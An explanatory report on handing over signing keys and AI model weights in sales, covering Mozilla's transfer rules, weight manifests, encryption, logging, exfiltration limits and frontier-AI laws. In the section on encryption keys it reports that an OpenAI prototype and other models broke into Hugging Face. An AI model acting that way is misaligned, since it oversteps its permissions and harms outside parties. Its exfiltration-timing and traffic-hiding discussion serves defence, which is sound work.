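A signing key is a secret number that lets its holder produce digital signatures. Certificate authorities use them to sign certificates, which link a website's name to its own key. A browser comes with a list of certificate authorities' root certificates and accepts a website's certificate if its signature leads back to one of them. Anyone who obtains the secret key behind a root certificate could therefore impersonate a bank's website to people whose internet traffic they can redirect.

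Such a key is as easy to copy as a dataset, and browser makers have had to write rules for when a key changes hands. Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, has some of the most detailed rules. Its *Improving Transparency and Assurance in the Web PKI* (2026) announced the current version, which took effect on 1 July 2026.

Under Mozilla's policy, certificate authorities should not assume that "trust is transferable". They must notify Mozilla before any change in who owns or controls the certificates or the operations, and should also report doubtful cases. The policy has separate rules for changes of owner, operating organisation and location, because one sale may involve any combination of these.

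When a certificate authority gets a new owner, Mozilla assesses whether the change makes the authority more likely to break the rules. It looks at whether the audited systems, controls and staff will remain, and whether the buyer has run a certificate authority before. If it finds new or increased risk, it must hold a public discussion. If concerns remain unresolved, the authority may not issue new certificates.

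When another organisation takes over the work of a certificate authority, by purchase or contract, the old operator remains responsible for the secret key until Mozilla receives an auditor's confirmation that the transfer succeeded. The new operator may not issue certificates until it shows that its audits, documents and systems are in place.

If the sale or contract requires moving the key to another site, auditors first review the transfer plan. The old site stops issuing certificates, and an audit there confirms that the key is ready to move. The parties then physically hand over either the encrypted key or the tamper-resistant device that holds it, along with the separate keys that several people must use together to unlock it. Auditors watch the handover, and the parties record it on video. Another audit at the new site checks that the key stayed secure during the move.

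Witnessing the handover cannot reveal a copy that someone made years earlier. Mozilla therefore requires audits from the creation of each key until browsers stop accepting it, with no gaps between audit periods, which applies continuity of knowledge to a secret. A root key must also be no more than five years old when it is offered to Mozilla, and Mozilla stops accepting it for websites 15 years after its creation, so even an undetected copy eventually loses most of its value.

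The location rules do not expressly require the old operator to destroy its backup copies of the key. The parties should add this requirement to the transfer plan and have the same auditors witness the destruction.

The 2026 rules no longer require a public discussion every time the buyer is new to Mozilla's programme. Wilson (2026), in *MRSP 3.1*, explains that the discussion now depends on risk, and that buying a working business without material changes does not in itself indicate more risk. Mozilla therefore avoids a public debate whenever an investment fund buys a well-run company. But the fund might promise to change nothing and then cut the security team a year later. Mozilla requires notice of operational changes that could affect compliance, so it would have a second chance to intervene if the company reported the cuts.

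### WoSign's undisclosed purchase of StartCom

Mozilla drafted its separate guidance on owners, staff and locations in May and June 2015 (Mozilla, 2015). That November, WoSign, a Chinese certificate authority, completed its purchase of StartCom, an Israeli one. Neither company told Mozilla, although Mozilla's policy already required notice of a change of ownership.

The purchase came to light in 2016, while Mozilla was investigating other problems at WoSign. The most serious was that WoSign had backdated certificates to avoid a ban on an obsolete algorithm. Because StartCom was under the same control, Mozilla could no longer treat StartCom's record as independent evidence of its reliability. In October 2016 Mozilla announced that Firefox would reject any certificate from either company dated after 21 October. Google and Apple also took action against them, and StartCom stopped issuing certificates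 at the start of 2018.

The hidden sale was only part of the case against WoSign and StartCom, so the case is not evidence that browser makers would reject a certificate authority for late notice alone. But it shows how much a buyer can lose by staying silent. If WoSign had disclosed the purchase, Mozilla could have asked for an audit and for StartCom's systems to remain separate.

The remedy relied on the date written in each certificate, and WoSign had already falsified such dates. Mozilla therefore warned that it would withdraw trust completely if it found more backdating. The alternative, rejecting every existing certificate at once, would have disrupted many websites that had done nothing wrong.

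### Moving Symantec's customers to DigiCert

Symantec, then one of the largest certificate authorities, had issued certificates improperly and failed to supervise partners that issued them on its behalf. In 2017 Google and Mozilla decided to gradually stop accepting Symantec's old root certificates. DigiCert, a competitor, agreed in August to buy Symantec's certificate business and completed the purchase on 31 October.

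DigiCert bought Symantec's certificate customers and brands, but it could not restore confidence in the old keys. From 1 December 2017 it issued the replacement certificates through its own systems. Google Chrome stopped accepting the older Symantec certificates in April 2018 and most of the rest in October 2018. Website owners therefore had published deadlines and a working supplier while they changed over, but browsers displayed a warning to visitors of any site that missed a deadline.

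The buyer of a compromised system can set up a new key, move users to it while the old one still works, and then make the old one useless on a date announced in advance. If someone is misusing the old key, the buyer has to shorten the overlap and accept some disruption.

### Why replacing a key works better than replacing data

A signing key is useful only while other people's computers accept its signatures. Once browser makers remove a root certificate, a thief with a copy of its key can deceive only people who have not updated their browsers, so no one has to find the copy.

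Other secrets depend less on what somebody else accepts, so replacing them achieves less.

| What the old holder copied | What replacement achieves | What the copy can still do |
|---|---|---|
| Password | Blocks future logins | Open other accounts that use the same password |
| Signing key | Makes new signatures useless on updated computers | Deceive computers that still accept the old key |
| Encryption key | Protects data encrypted with the new key | Open any earlier copy of the data |
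| Passport number | Lets the authorities cancel the old passport | Make a fraudulent message more convincing |
| Genetic data | Nothing, because nobody can replace their DNA | Reveal health risks and family relationships for life |

Encryption keys are easily confused with signing keys during a handover. If a departing administrator has an encrypted backup at home and the key to it, they can still open that backup after the new operator changes the key on its own systems.

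The incoming operator should therefore replace every key and password it can, and treat any data that someone may already have copied as permanently exposed. Marriott had to warn its guests because no change to its network could get their records back. The most reliable way to protect data that nobody has copied yet is to hand over less of it. Before the sale, the outgoing operator should delete whatever neither company needs, such as the passport numbers of guests who checked out years ago.

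## Listing and locking down every copy of a model's weights

Before a company hands over an AI model, it has to find every copy of the weights. Stolen weights can run on the thief's own computers without anyone's approval, whereas browser makers can make a stolen signing key nearly useless by rejecting its signatures. An unlisted copy is also likely to keep its old passwords and users after the handover, because nobody will know to change them.

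### The copies to look for

Training a large model can take months, and computers fail along the way, so the training program regularly saves snapshots of the weights, called checkpoints, from which it can restart. A late checkpoint may be almost as capable as the finished model and more dangerous, because much of the training that teaches a model to refuse harmful requests comes near the end.

Engineers then make more versions of the finished model. They fine-tune it, which means training it a little more for a particular task. Some fine-tuning produces only an adapter, a small file of changes that is used with the original weights. Engineers also compress models by storing each number with fewer bits. Going from eight bits to four halves the file size, often with little loss of quality, so a compressed copy is quicker to steal.

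A company also keeps backups of the weights, and each rented server running the model may save them on its own disk so that it can restart quickly. A business partner may hold a copy to serve its customers, and an outside evaluator may hold one for safety tests. The speaker in *Security*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, said researchers at AI companies sometimes still kept weights on their laptops. *Securing the AI Lifecycle*, a guide from the American research institute RAND, advises developers to store weights on secure servers, not local devices.

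Searching every disk for the final model's hash will find only exact copies, because compressing the weights, encrypting them or saving them in another file format produces a different hash. The team should also look for very large files of any kind, and follow the records from each training run to see which checkpoints the program saved, who converted them and where they went. Small adapters need a separate search, because a search for large files will miss them.

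### What to record about each copy

A weight manifest has one row for each copy, even when several copies are identical.

| Field | What to record | Why the incoming operator needs it |
|---|---|---|
| Copy number | A number that the company never reuses | To tell identical copies apart |
| Origin | Model, version, and the training run or copy it came from | To trace compressed and fine-tuned versions |
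| Form | Final, checkpoint, fine-tuned, adapter, compressed or backup | To judge what a thief could do with it |
| Size | Exact number of bytes | To compare with storage bills and network traffic |
| Hashes | One for the readable weights and one for the encrypted file | To check the file without decrypting it |
| Location | Company, building, account and folder, or the drive's serial number | To find the copy and everyone who hosts it |
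| Encryption key | The key's name and the device that holds it | To replace the key or destroy it |
| Access | Every person and program that can read the copy | To remove those who no longer need it |
| Responsible person | One named employee and a deputy | To have someone who must answer questions |
| Purpose and end date | Why the copy exists and when to delete it | To avoid inheriting copies nobody uses |
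| Last check | Date, method and name of the checker | To fix the last trusted state |

The location field has to include subcontractors. If a developer rents servers from a firm that itself rents them from a cloud provider, the row should list both companies, since an intruder could reach the weights through either.

The manifest should identify each encryption key but never include the key itself. A thief could still learn from it exactly where to look, so only a few people should be able to read the whole list. Both operators sign it digitally at the handover so that either can detect a later change. As with a nuclear inventory, the company should record corrections as new entries and leave the old ones in place.

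### An example with five copies

Suppose a company is selling a model with a trillion parameters (the individual numbers that make up the weights). It finds five copies of the weights. The table shows the most important fields, with each hash of the readable weights shortened to its first four characters.

| Copy | What it is | Where it is | Size | Hash | Key | Responsible person |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
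| 1 | Final model | Company's data centre | 1 TB | 7c1e | K1 | Lindqvist |
| 2 | Backup of copy 1 | Second data centre | 1 TB | 7c1e | K2 | Okafor |
| 3 | Late checkpoint | Rented storage | 2 TB | b40d | K3 | None |
| 4 | Compressed version of copy 1 | Rented servers | 0.5 TB | e952 | K4 | Tan |
| 5 | Copy for safety tests | Evaluator's laboratory | 1 TB | 7c1e | K5 | Moreau |

If the full hashes of copies 1, 2 and 5 match, those copies are identical. Hashes cannot link copies 3 and 4 to the final model, so the team needs the training and conversion records to confirm what those copies are.

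Copy 3 has no responsible person because the engineer who saved it left in March. It is like an orphan source, and since it predates most of the safety training, it may be the worst of the five to lose. The company should appoint a temporary custodian that day, suspend all access and save the logs before it decides whether to keep the checkpoint. If the logs show that key K3 was used in May, the cause could be an automatic job still running under the engineer's name, or it could be an intruder. The company might never find out if it deleted the checkpoint just to tidy up its list.

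Storage bills provide another check. Copies 3 and 4 are with the same cloud provider and take up 2.5 TB. If the provider charges the company for 4.5 TB, the extra 2 TB might be ordinary data, but it is also exactly the size of another checkpoint. This comparison works like a material balance, though it can only reveal copies the company is paying for.

Copy 5 raises a different problem because Moreau works for the evaluator and doesn't take orders from the seller. The seller should also name one of its own employees, and the contract should require the evaluator to answer questions about the copy and provide evidence when deleting it.

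### Hashes and encryption keys

RAND recommends combining hashes with digital signatures, which show who approved a file as well as whether it has changed. This matters to a buyer because an intruder could replace the weights with a version trained to misbehave. But if the intruder altered the model before anyone recorded a hash, the altered file will match the recorded hash.

Encryption makes a stolen file useless to anyone without the key. A hardware security module should protect this key. The module is a tamper-resistant device that holds a master key and never releases it. Typically, the master key encrypts the key that encrypts the weights. When a server needs to run the model, it sends the encrypted key to the module. The module checks that the server has permission, decrypts the key, sends it back and records the request.

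The module's record shows when someone opened the weights and which account they used, but not what happened next. In an ordinary server, the weights are readable in memory while the model runs, so an intruder who controls the server can copy them.

OpenAI locked down an internal prototype after it and several other OpenAI models broke into Hugging Face, a website where developers share AI models, in July 2026. Fortune (2026) reported that the company had since "deactivated, encrypted, and restricted it from research access". Deactivating a model stops the company's own servers from running it, while encryption and access restrictions make the stored weights harder to steal. All three measures protect only the copies the company knows about.

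### Approvals and logs

Under two-person approval, nobody can export the weights or use the most important keys alone. One employee makes the request, another approves it, and the module does not act without both. The two should work in different teams, so that one manager cannot order both to agree.

An approval record shows that two accounts took part, but the second signature adds little if an intruder controls both accounts or an employee approves every request without reading it. Staff should also avoid approving requests in an ordinary chat system. The newsletter writer thezvi reported in *AI #192*, in October 2026, that security testers had got into the Slack workspace of Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, by exploiting flaws in third-party products.

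Access logs should record every time someone reads, copies or exports weights, uses a key or changes a permission. An operator that can edit its own logs could hide a theft or a mistake, so the system should send each entry immediately to storage that the operator cannot change, ideally run by another company. Each entry can also include the hash of the one before it, so that deleting an entry leaves a mismatch. If an outsider regularly receives the latest hash, the operator cannot secretly rewrite the whole log. The system should write an entry every minute even when nothing happens, so that a gap is easy to see.

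A theft can look like normal work even in a complete log. In October 2026 an attacker used credentials belonging to Fireworks AI, a company that runs AI models for other businesses, to read driving licence data held by Uber. According to *Fireworks AI Breach* (David, 2026), Uber's alerts never went off, because the credentials were valid. Alerts for weights should therefore depend on what an account does as well as whether it has permission. For example, an alert should go off if a server that normally loads a model once a week reads the whole file three times in a night.

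### How long it takes to steal a model

Large models take a long time to send over a slow connection. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, takes up 1 terabyte. A thief could send the whole file in about 13 minutes at 10 gigabits a second, but would need about 93 days at 1 megabit a second.

| Outgoing speed | 1 TB at eight bits per parameter | 0.5 TB at four bits per parameter |
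|---|---|---|
| 10 gigabits a second | 13 minutes | 7 minutes |
| 1 gigabit a second | 2.2 hours | 1.1 hours |
| 100 megabits a second | 22 hours | 11 hours |
| 10 megabits a second | 9.3 days | 4.6 days |
| 1 megabit a second | 93 days | 46 days |

An alert that reaches a guard after an hour is too late at the highest speed, but at the lowest speed a thief would have sent less than 0.05 per cent of the larger file by then. The limit has to apply to the combined traffic on all routes out of the protected area. If ten machines can each send 1 megabit a second, a thief who controls all of them needs only about nine days to send the larger file.

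A very low limit on outgoing data is difficult because the model also has to send answers to its users. If a busy service sends 100 megabits of answers every second, a thief who hides stolen data in 1 per cent of that traffic gets 1 megabit a second. It helps to put the machines that hold the weights behind a separate gateway that passes only text in the expected format, and to set the limit as close as possible to what users need.

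A speed limit on outgoing traffic is particularly useful after a monitoring gap. Suppose the logs are missing for a week, but a separate device limited outgoing traffic to 1 megabit a second throughout. At most 76 gigabytes could have left over the network, less than 8 per cent of the 1 TB model. Without the limit, the new operator would have to assume that someone could have taken the whole model. It still has to check whether a theft began before the gap and whether anyone could have carried a disk out, since one 20 TB drive can hold 20 copies of this model.

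### RAND's five security levels

Much of the current vocabulary for protecting weights comes from *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 RAND report by Nevo, Karpur and colleagues. The report identified 38 ways to attack a developer and estimated which attackers could carry out each one, according to a summary of the same title by Irregular, a security company whose chief executive co-wrote the report. The report then defined five security levels (SLs), each by the strongest attacker that a system at that level should be able to stop.

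| Level | Attackers the system should be able to stop |
|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs |
| SL2 | Professionals looking for an easy target |
| SL3 | Cybercrime syndicates and insiders |
| SL4 | Leading state hacking organisations in their routine operations |
| SL5 | The most capable states when the weights are a top priority |

Theft may still be possible even at SL5. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026), which proposes detailed requirements for this top level, describes it as protection that "could plausibly thwart" such an operation.

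The levels help a buyer ask which attackers the seller has prepared for, but each level applies to one system, and a model's weights may be stored on several. If the main data centre meets SL3 but a researcher has a readable copy on a laptop that meets only SL1, a thief will target the laptop. The buyer should therefore ask for the level of every location on the manifest and treat the lowest as the model's level.

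### Later advice on inventories and hardware

RAND's later guide to the AI lifecycle lists 19 controls for model weights in an appendix. One is a central inventory of "production ML models", with rules for who can use them. This is a sensible start, but taken literally it leaves out checkpoints, test copies and retired models. The guide's main page on weights lists six controls and doesn't mention an inventory. A developer that read only that page could encrypt every copy it knew about without looking for others.

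The guide also recommends regular backups. These protect a company against losing its model, but each one is another copy that someone could steal. For a model worth billions of dollars, two encrypted backups in separate places are probably worth the risk, but old checkpoints usually don't need backups.

In *AI Security Priorities* (2026), Gekker, Steratore and colleagues put more emphasis on hardware. They consulted more than 20 experts, 14 of whom took part in a workshop to score possible priorities for the whole field. Confidential computing ranked fourth for importance, methods for auditing AI companies seventh, and a tamper-proof module for weights eighth.

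Confidential computing protects data while a computer is using it. The processor keeps part of its memory encrypted, so even the server's administrator cannot read that part. Before it receives the decryption key for the weights, the processor computes a hash of the software it is running and signs the hash with a key built into the chip. The key server checks the signature and releases the decryption key only if the hash is on an approved list. This is good evidence that the decryption key went to approved software on a genuine chip, though a flaw in the software or the chip could still expose the weights.

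A secure weight module would go further by putting the weights inside specialised hardware designed to resist theft and misuse. Engineers still have to develop it, so a company selling a model this year cannot count on having one.

Both are forms of hardware-enforced custody, in which a device blocks access to the weights even if an employee wants to allow it. But anyone who can edit the approved software list, or replace the people who approve requests, can open the weights. The incoming operator therefore has to take over those powers as well as the machines, and the manifest should list who has them.

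Neither of Gekker and colleagues' top-ten lists includes an inventory of copies, although hardware can protect only the copies stored inside it. The list of the ten most cost-effective priorities, which accounts for each one's difficulty and how much work others are already doing, also omits the three measures that ranked highly for protecting or auditing weights. Most companies should find their unlisted copies before buying new hardware, because the search costs little and the hardware's protection depends on it.

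The agenda discloses a conflict of interest. Three of its authors work for Irregular, which sells security assessments and audits to AI developers and could gain business from the recommendations. RAND had independent reviewers check the work with this in mind. The conflict is a reason for caution about exactly where the agenda ranks audits, but much less so for confidential computing, which many other companies sell.

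### Which levels developers claim

Public claims about security are hard to compare because developers often use their own scales. In May 2025, Anthropic announced that it had applied its "ASL-3" security standard to a new model, with two-person approval for access to weights and early limits on outgoing traffic. The standard was aimed mainly at non-state attackers. ASL-3 is Anthropic's own level, so applying it is not a claim to meet RAND's similarly named SL3. Google DeepMind's 2025 safety framework did use RAND's levels, but as recommended targets for models with particular dangerous capabilities, not as a claim to have reached them.

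The Financial Times' *Anthropic and OpenAI systems vulnerable to Chinese state hackers* (2026) reported on 4 December that outside reviews had found the labs insufficiently protected against sophisticated attacks aimed at stealing weights. If the reviews are right, neither company should claim SL5, and SL4 would be doubtful, though both could still be well protected against ordinary criminals.

A buyer should not accept a security level without seeing the assessment behind it. The buyer needs to know who did the assessment, who paid for it, which locations were tested, when, and what was found. An assessment from before the sale talks may describe a security team that has since left. If the seller has only assessed itself, the buyer can hire an outside firm to test the two or three locations that matter most.

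### The public record of stolen weights

The International AI Safety Report, a government-backed scientific assessment chaired by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, found no publicly confirmed theft of model weights as of December 2025.

Weights had already leaked in other ways. In early 2023 Meta gave its LLaMA model to approved researchers, and within about a week someone had posted the weights online. In January 2024 a compressed model from Mistral, a French developer, appeared on Hugging Face. Mistral's chief executive said that an employee of a customer with early access had leaked it. Both developers had chosen to share the weights, so no one had to break in for people without permission to be able to run the models. Mistral had put a hidden mark in its copy. A developer can give each partner a copy with a different mark, which helps trace a leak, but only after the model has turned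 up somewhere. Each marked copy has its own hash, which the manifest has to record.

The closest thing to a confirmed theft came in November 2026. Fireworks AI had discovered on 6 October that someone was using its internal credentials. *警惕AI資安風險* (林, 2026) recounts that the company first said it had not detected unauthorised access to customers' models or datasets. On 9 November, after an investigation with an outside security firm, it said the attacker had reached secrets, datasets and "incomplete model weights" in a limited number of accounts.

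On 24 October an attacker got into Fireworks AI's development machines through the cloud provider that hosted them. Claims Journal's *Nvidia-Backed Fireworks AI Notifies Customers of Its Second Hack in Weeks* (2026) cites a person familiar with the matter who said the breach involved tens of thousands of files, some containing customer data. A customer that had listed only "Fireworks" as the location of its data would not have known to ask about the cloud provider.

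The incident is a confirmed case of unauthorised access to weights, but it isn't clear how serious the loss was or whether anyone stole a complete model. Whoever gained access may not have copied the files, and half of a large model is normally useless on its own. But Fireworks specialises in open models, whose weights anyone can download. If a customer had fine-tuned one of them, a thief who took only the customer's adapter could combine it with the public weights to get a working model.

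Fireworks linked the attack to a financially motivated group that sells stolen access to AI models. The group may have cared more about passwords than weights, so the criminals reached weights without necessarily looking for them.

Customers could do little afterwards. Greig (2026), in *AI company Fireworks says hackers stole data, billing info during October breaches*, reports that Notion, which makes workplace software, disconnected its systems and deleted all its data from Fireworks after Fireworks notified it on 2 November. The deletion protected the data from later intruders but could not affect anything the attackers had copied in October.

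### Why an absence of detected theft is weak evidence

Copying a model's weights leaves the original in place, so a later inventory cannot reveal a theft that nobody noticed in the logs or network traffic. Such a theft may be discovered only if the thief publishes the model, boasts about it or gets caught for something else. A state that runs the model in its own data centre has no reason to publish it or boast about it. The public record is even less complete, because a company that detects a theft may not disclose it.

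A lack of alarms should reassure a buyer only to the extent that the seller would have detected a theft. Suppose, for illustration, that the buyer initially sees a 10 per cent chance that someone has copied the weights. If the seller would have detected 95 per cent of thefts, finding no sign of one lowers that chance to about 0.6 per cent. If the seller would have detected 30 per cent, it falls only to about 7 per cent.

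Fireworks may have reported honestly what it knew in its first statement, but it did not know enough. A seller that says it has "no evidence" of theft should explain which logs it searched, what dates they cover and which copies of the weights they leave out.

The seller can also measure how well its alarms work by asking outside testers to steal a decoy, a file of random numbers that is the same size as the model and protected in the same way as the weights. If the testers try 20 methods and the alarms catch 18, the detection rate for those methods is 90 per cent. The true rate is probably lower, because a real thief may know a method the testers didn't try. The tests should also cover the backups and the copies held by partners and evaluators, where the seller may have no alarms.

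Even a perfect manifest covers only the weights. RAND has extended its five security levels to algorithmic insights, the techniques and design knowledge that developers use to build models. These are harder to contain because they are spread across code, documents, messages and people's memories. An employee who leaves with no files may still know how to build a similar model, so the buyer needs confidentiality agreements as well as the manifest.

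## Moving model weights through a sale, restructuring or insolvency

Once the seller knows where every copy of the weights is, the parties can plan the transfer. How much has to move depends on the form of the deal. If the buyer purchases the developer's shares, the developer still exists, and its weights, keys and cloud accounts can stay where they are. If the buyer purchases only the model, someone has to copy the weights to the buyer's systems and delete the seller's copies.

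After a share purchase, the buyer should normally leave the weights in place for at least 90 days. Moving them creates new copies at a time when few people understand both companies' networks.

### From first talks to 90 days after closing

No standard procedure exists for handing over model weights. The timetable below combines steps taken mostly from practice with other assets, and the last column gives the origin of each step. It assumes a friendly sale that takes about six months. Day 0 is closing, when control passes to the buyer.

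| Day | Step | Where the step comes from |
|---|---|---|
| −180 | The seller stops deleting logs and keeps the weights out of the data room | Sales of companies with sensitive data |
| −150 | The buyer reads the hosting contracts and licences and lists the consents it needs | Lawyers' advice on AI deals |
| −120 | The seller completes the weight manifest, and the buyer's specialists test it | Nuclear inventories |
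| −90 | The parties sign the contract, apply for consents and agree on what the seller may change before closing | NRC lead times and lawyers' advice on AI deals |
| −30 | An outside firm searches the seller's network for intruders | Marriott's purchase of Starwood |
| −7 | The seller freezes copying, and both parties check the hashes and take joint control of exports | Joint inventories and transfers of root keys |
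| 0 | Both parties sign the manifest, and the buyer's staff take over approvals | Drug and nuclear inventories |
| 1–14 | The buyer searches the network again with its own tools and keeps it separate from its own | Marriott's purchase of Starwood |
| 15–30 | The buyer encrypts every copy it keeps under new keys | Replacement of compromised keys |
| 31–60 | The seller, hosts and evaluators confirm that they have deleted leftover copies | Data deletion contracts |
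| 90 | The buyer repeats the inventory and decides whether to join the networks | Nuclear inventories |

The two searches for intruders have the clearest support, because Marriott found the malware in Starwood's network within weeks of installing the right tools. The freeze on copying has the weakest support, because it comes from the rule against moving material during an inventory, and a thief can copy a file without moving it.

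A rushed sale can shorten the intervals but should keep the order, especially the removal of intruders before the replacement of keys.

### Keeping the weights out of the data room

In a June 2026 article, the law firm Katten advises buyers to identify the target's weights, fine-tuning layers, open-source components and cloud dependencies. At first, a summary of the manifest is enough for this, and the seller can post it in the data room, a private website where possible buyers read the seller's documents. The seller should show the full manifest, with its locations and key names, only to a few of the preferred buyer's specialists at the seller's office.

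Bidders should test the model on the seller's servers rather than receive a copy of the weights. If four bidders each receive a copy and one buys the company, nobody can prove that the other three have deleted theirs. The seller should also limit the number of questions each bidder can ask, since a competitor could use a very large set of answers to train an imitation.

The buyer also needs to know that it will receive the model it tested. Katten warns that between signing and closing, a seller may retrain its models, change their datasets or alter their safety guardrails. The seller should record the hash of the tested version, and the contract should require the buyer's consent before the seller replaces that version, weakens access controls or cuts the security budget.

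### Freezing copies and sharing control of the keys

The freeze should ban exports and new stored copies but allow loads onto servers already on the manifest, with each load logged. A complete ban on copying would shut down the service, because each new server has to load the weights before it can answer users. If a training run is under way, the seller can pause it or add every new checkpoint to the manifest.

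During the last week, one person from each company should have to approve any export of the weights. The buyer's approver should be able to block an export but have no say in the seller's ordinary use of the model. A wider veto could amount to taking control before the authorities clear the deal, which competition law may prohibit. It would also let the buyer push for a lower price by threatening to stop the seller's service. If the companies compete, a neutral firm can approve exports on the buyer's behalf.

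At closing, the buyer takes over the accounts that can change permissions, approve software and appoint approvers. Some of the seller's engineers may need access for a few more weeks. Each should have a separate account with an end date, so that the buyer can see who did what and access does not continue by default.

### Replacing the keys and deleting leftover copies

Using a machine it knows to be clean, the buyer decrypts each copy, compares its hash with the manifest and encrypts it under a new key. It then reads the new file back and runs the model on a fixed set of questions. The buyer should destroy the old key and the old file only after these checks succeed, because a faulty conversion could otherwise leave it with no usable copy.

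Many systems encrypt the weights with one key and protect that key with a master key. Changing only the master key takes seconds, but the weights stay encrypted with the same key, so an intruder who already has that key can decrypt any copy they later obtain. The buyer has to change both keys, which means re-encrypting the weights. Re-encrypting the five copies in the earlier example, 5.5 TB in total, takes about an hour and a half at 1 GB a second.

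By day 60, the manifest should list each copy as kept by the buyer, kept by another company under a licence, or deleted. The buyer needs the same evidence of deletion as it does for any other sensitive data.

### Hosting contracts that end with the sale

Few developers own all the computers that store and run their models. A cloud provider may have the right to refuse a new customer, so a buyer can acquire a developer but lose the servers that store its weights. Mayer Brown's *Portability of AI Compute Infrastructure in AI Acquisitions* (2026) describes the usual contract terms.

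Many cloud contracts forbid the customer to transfer the contract without the provider's written consent. Some treat any change in who controls the customer as a transfer, so the restriction can apply even if the buyer purchases shares and the customer's name stays the same. Some contracts also exclude the provider's competitors, which could matter if one cloud company buys a developer that uses another.

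If the parties close the deal without a required consent, the provider may be able to end the contract, raise the price or withdraw reserved computing capacity. It may also be able to demand immediate payment of the rest of the promised spending. A developer with 18 months and $50 million left on its contract could then owe the $50 million immediately and still have to find another host.

A forced move is also a security problem because engineers would have to copy the weights to a new provider in a hurry, perhaps before they had finished searching for intruders. The buyer should ask the provider for consent well before closing and for a wind-down period of at least 90 days if the contract ends. During that period, the provider should keep the logs and access controls running and delete its copies only after the buyer confirms that the new ones work.

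Mayer Brown suggests making the provider's consent a condition of closing when a contract is essential to the deal. Sellers resist this because it lets an outside company stop the sale, but the condition is worth insisting on when one provider holds most copies of the weights.

### The buyer's duties under New York's RAISE Act

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act regulates developers of frontier models, which it defines as general-purpose models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. The governor signed the final amendments on 27 March 2026, and the Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*.

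The final version of the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* defines a frontier developer as a person who has trained a frontier model or started to train one, and no clause passes the developer's duties to someone who buys the model. Amendments removed an earlier rule that would have done so. According to Baker McKenzie's summary of the bill passed in June 2025, a person who received full intellectual property rights in a frontier model, including the right to resell it, would have become a "large developer" with those duties if the seller kept none of the rights.

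How a sale affects the developer's duties depends on its form. If the buyer purchases the developer's shares, the company that trained the model keeps its duties. It may also gain new ones, because the Act places heavier duties on a developer that, together with its affiliates, had revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year. A small developer bought by a large company could pass that limit.

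A buyer that purchases only the model has not trained anything. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) likewise explains that companies that only use, deploy, license or host other developers' models are not frontier developers. The seller would still meet the definition of a frontier developer, even though it no longer had the weights.

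The answer is less certain if the buyer fine-tunes the model. The Act counts the computing used for the original training and for any later modifications "the developer applies to a preceding foundation model". A regulator could read this to mean that a small amount of extra training makes the buyer a developer. A court might disagree, because the buyer did not do the original training.

The Act mentions sales in one place. New York State Senate's *Large frontier developer disclosure* (2026) requires a large developer to file a disclosure statement and renew it whenever ownership of a frontier model is transferred. The statement lists the company's names, addresses, main owners and three contacts, but it need not list copies of the weights, the people who hold the keys or the buyer's security arrangements.

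It is also unclear whether a company that buys only the model has to file. The duty applies to large frontier developers, but the penalties section covers "any person" who operates a "large frontier model", a term the Act does not define. The penalty for failing to file is $1,000 a day. A buyer that plans to run the model in New York would spend much less on filing than on disputing the definition.

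The ownership list can also omit influential shareholders. A private company must name everyone with at least 5 per cent of its shares, but if the developer or its ultimate parent is publicly traded, the list covers only holders of at least 50 per cent. An investor with 40 per cent of a listed company might be able to choose its directors and still not appear on the list.

A buyer that discovers model weights were stolen before the purchase may not have to report the theft. The Act counts a theft of weights, even of the whole model, as a critical safety incident only if it results in death or injury.

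### Rules in California, Europe and Britain

MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* explains that New York took much of its law's final text from California's SB 53, which has been in force since January 2026. SB 53's heavier duties also start at annual revenue of $500 million, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025). It requires large developers to publish how they protect unreleased weights from unauthorised changes or transfers, but does not require anyone's consent to an authorised sale.

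The EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI helps developers show that they comply with the AI Act. For the most capable models, its security chapter calls for developers to keep a secure internal registry of where they store unreleased weights. A seller that follows the code should therefore already have part of a manifest. The code also gives developers five days to report a serious breach that includes the theft of weights, even if no one is injured. It contains no consent procedure for a sale.

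Governments have more power over buyers that raise national security concerns. The Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS) examines purchases that could give foreigners control of American businesses, and the president can block them. CFIUS has no role when one American-controlled company buys another. Britain's National Security and Investment Act 2021 can also apply to domestic buyers. In listed sensitive fields, which include some AI work, a buyer must get approval before it acquires a large enough stake, and a purchase completed without it is void.

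Export controls apply when technology goes to another country or, in some cases, to foreign nationals. The Biden administration issued a rule in January 2025 that would have required licences to export the weights of some advanced models. The Commerce Department rescinded it that year and had not replaced it when the law firm Morrison Foerster wrote its *M&A Annual Review 2025*. Other controls may still apply to a buyer's country, its owners or the chips it will use. Mayer Brown notes that a buyer may need US authorisation to take over access to computers abroad.

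| Rule | What a sale can require | Can officials stop the sale? |
|---|---|---|
| New York's RAISE Act | A renewed disclosure statement | No |
| California's SB 53 | No step specific to a sale | No |
| EU code of practice | No step specific to a sale | No |
| CFIUS review | Review of some foreign purchases | Yes, through the president |
| UK investment law | Approval in listed fields | Yes |
| US export controls | A licence for some foreign transfers | They can stop the export but not a domestic sale |
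| NRC licence transfer | Written consent to any change of control | Yes |

None of the AI laws requires consent comparable to that needed to transfer a nuclear licence. British investment approval comes closest in legal force, but it is mainly about whether the acquisition threatens national security. It does not routinely require the information the NRC collects under its six subjects, such as the state of the safety checks and the qualifications of the new staff. A domestic American sale of a frontier model could satisfy every rule in the table without any official asking who controls access to the weights.

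### OpenAI's recapitalisation

In October 2025 OpenAI reorganised its for-profit business as a public benefit corporation, which must consider a stated public purpose as well as profit. OpenAI's first plan would have ended the nonprofit parent's oversight of that business. The Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) explains that the company changed the plan after the attorneys general of Delaware and California became involved.

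Under the final arrangement, the nonprofit appoints and can remove the corporation's directors. If the NRC's test applied to AI, the first plan would almost certainly have been a change of control, but the final one might not have been, because the nonprofit's board could still replace the people who decide how the company uses its models.

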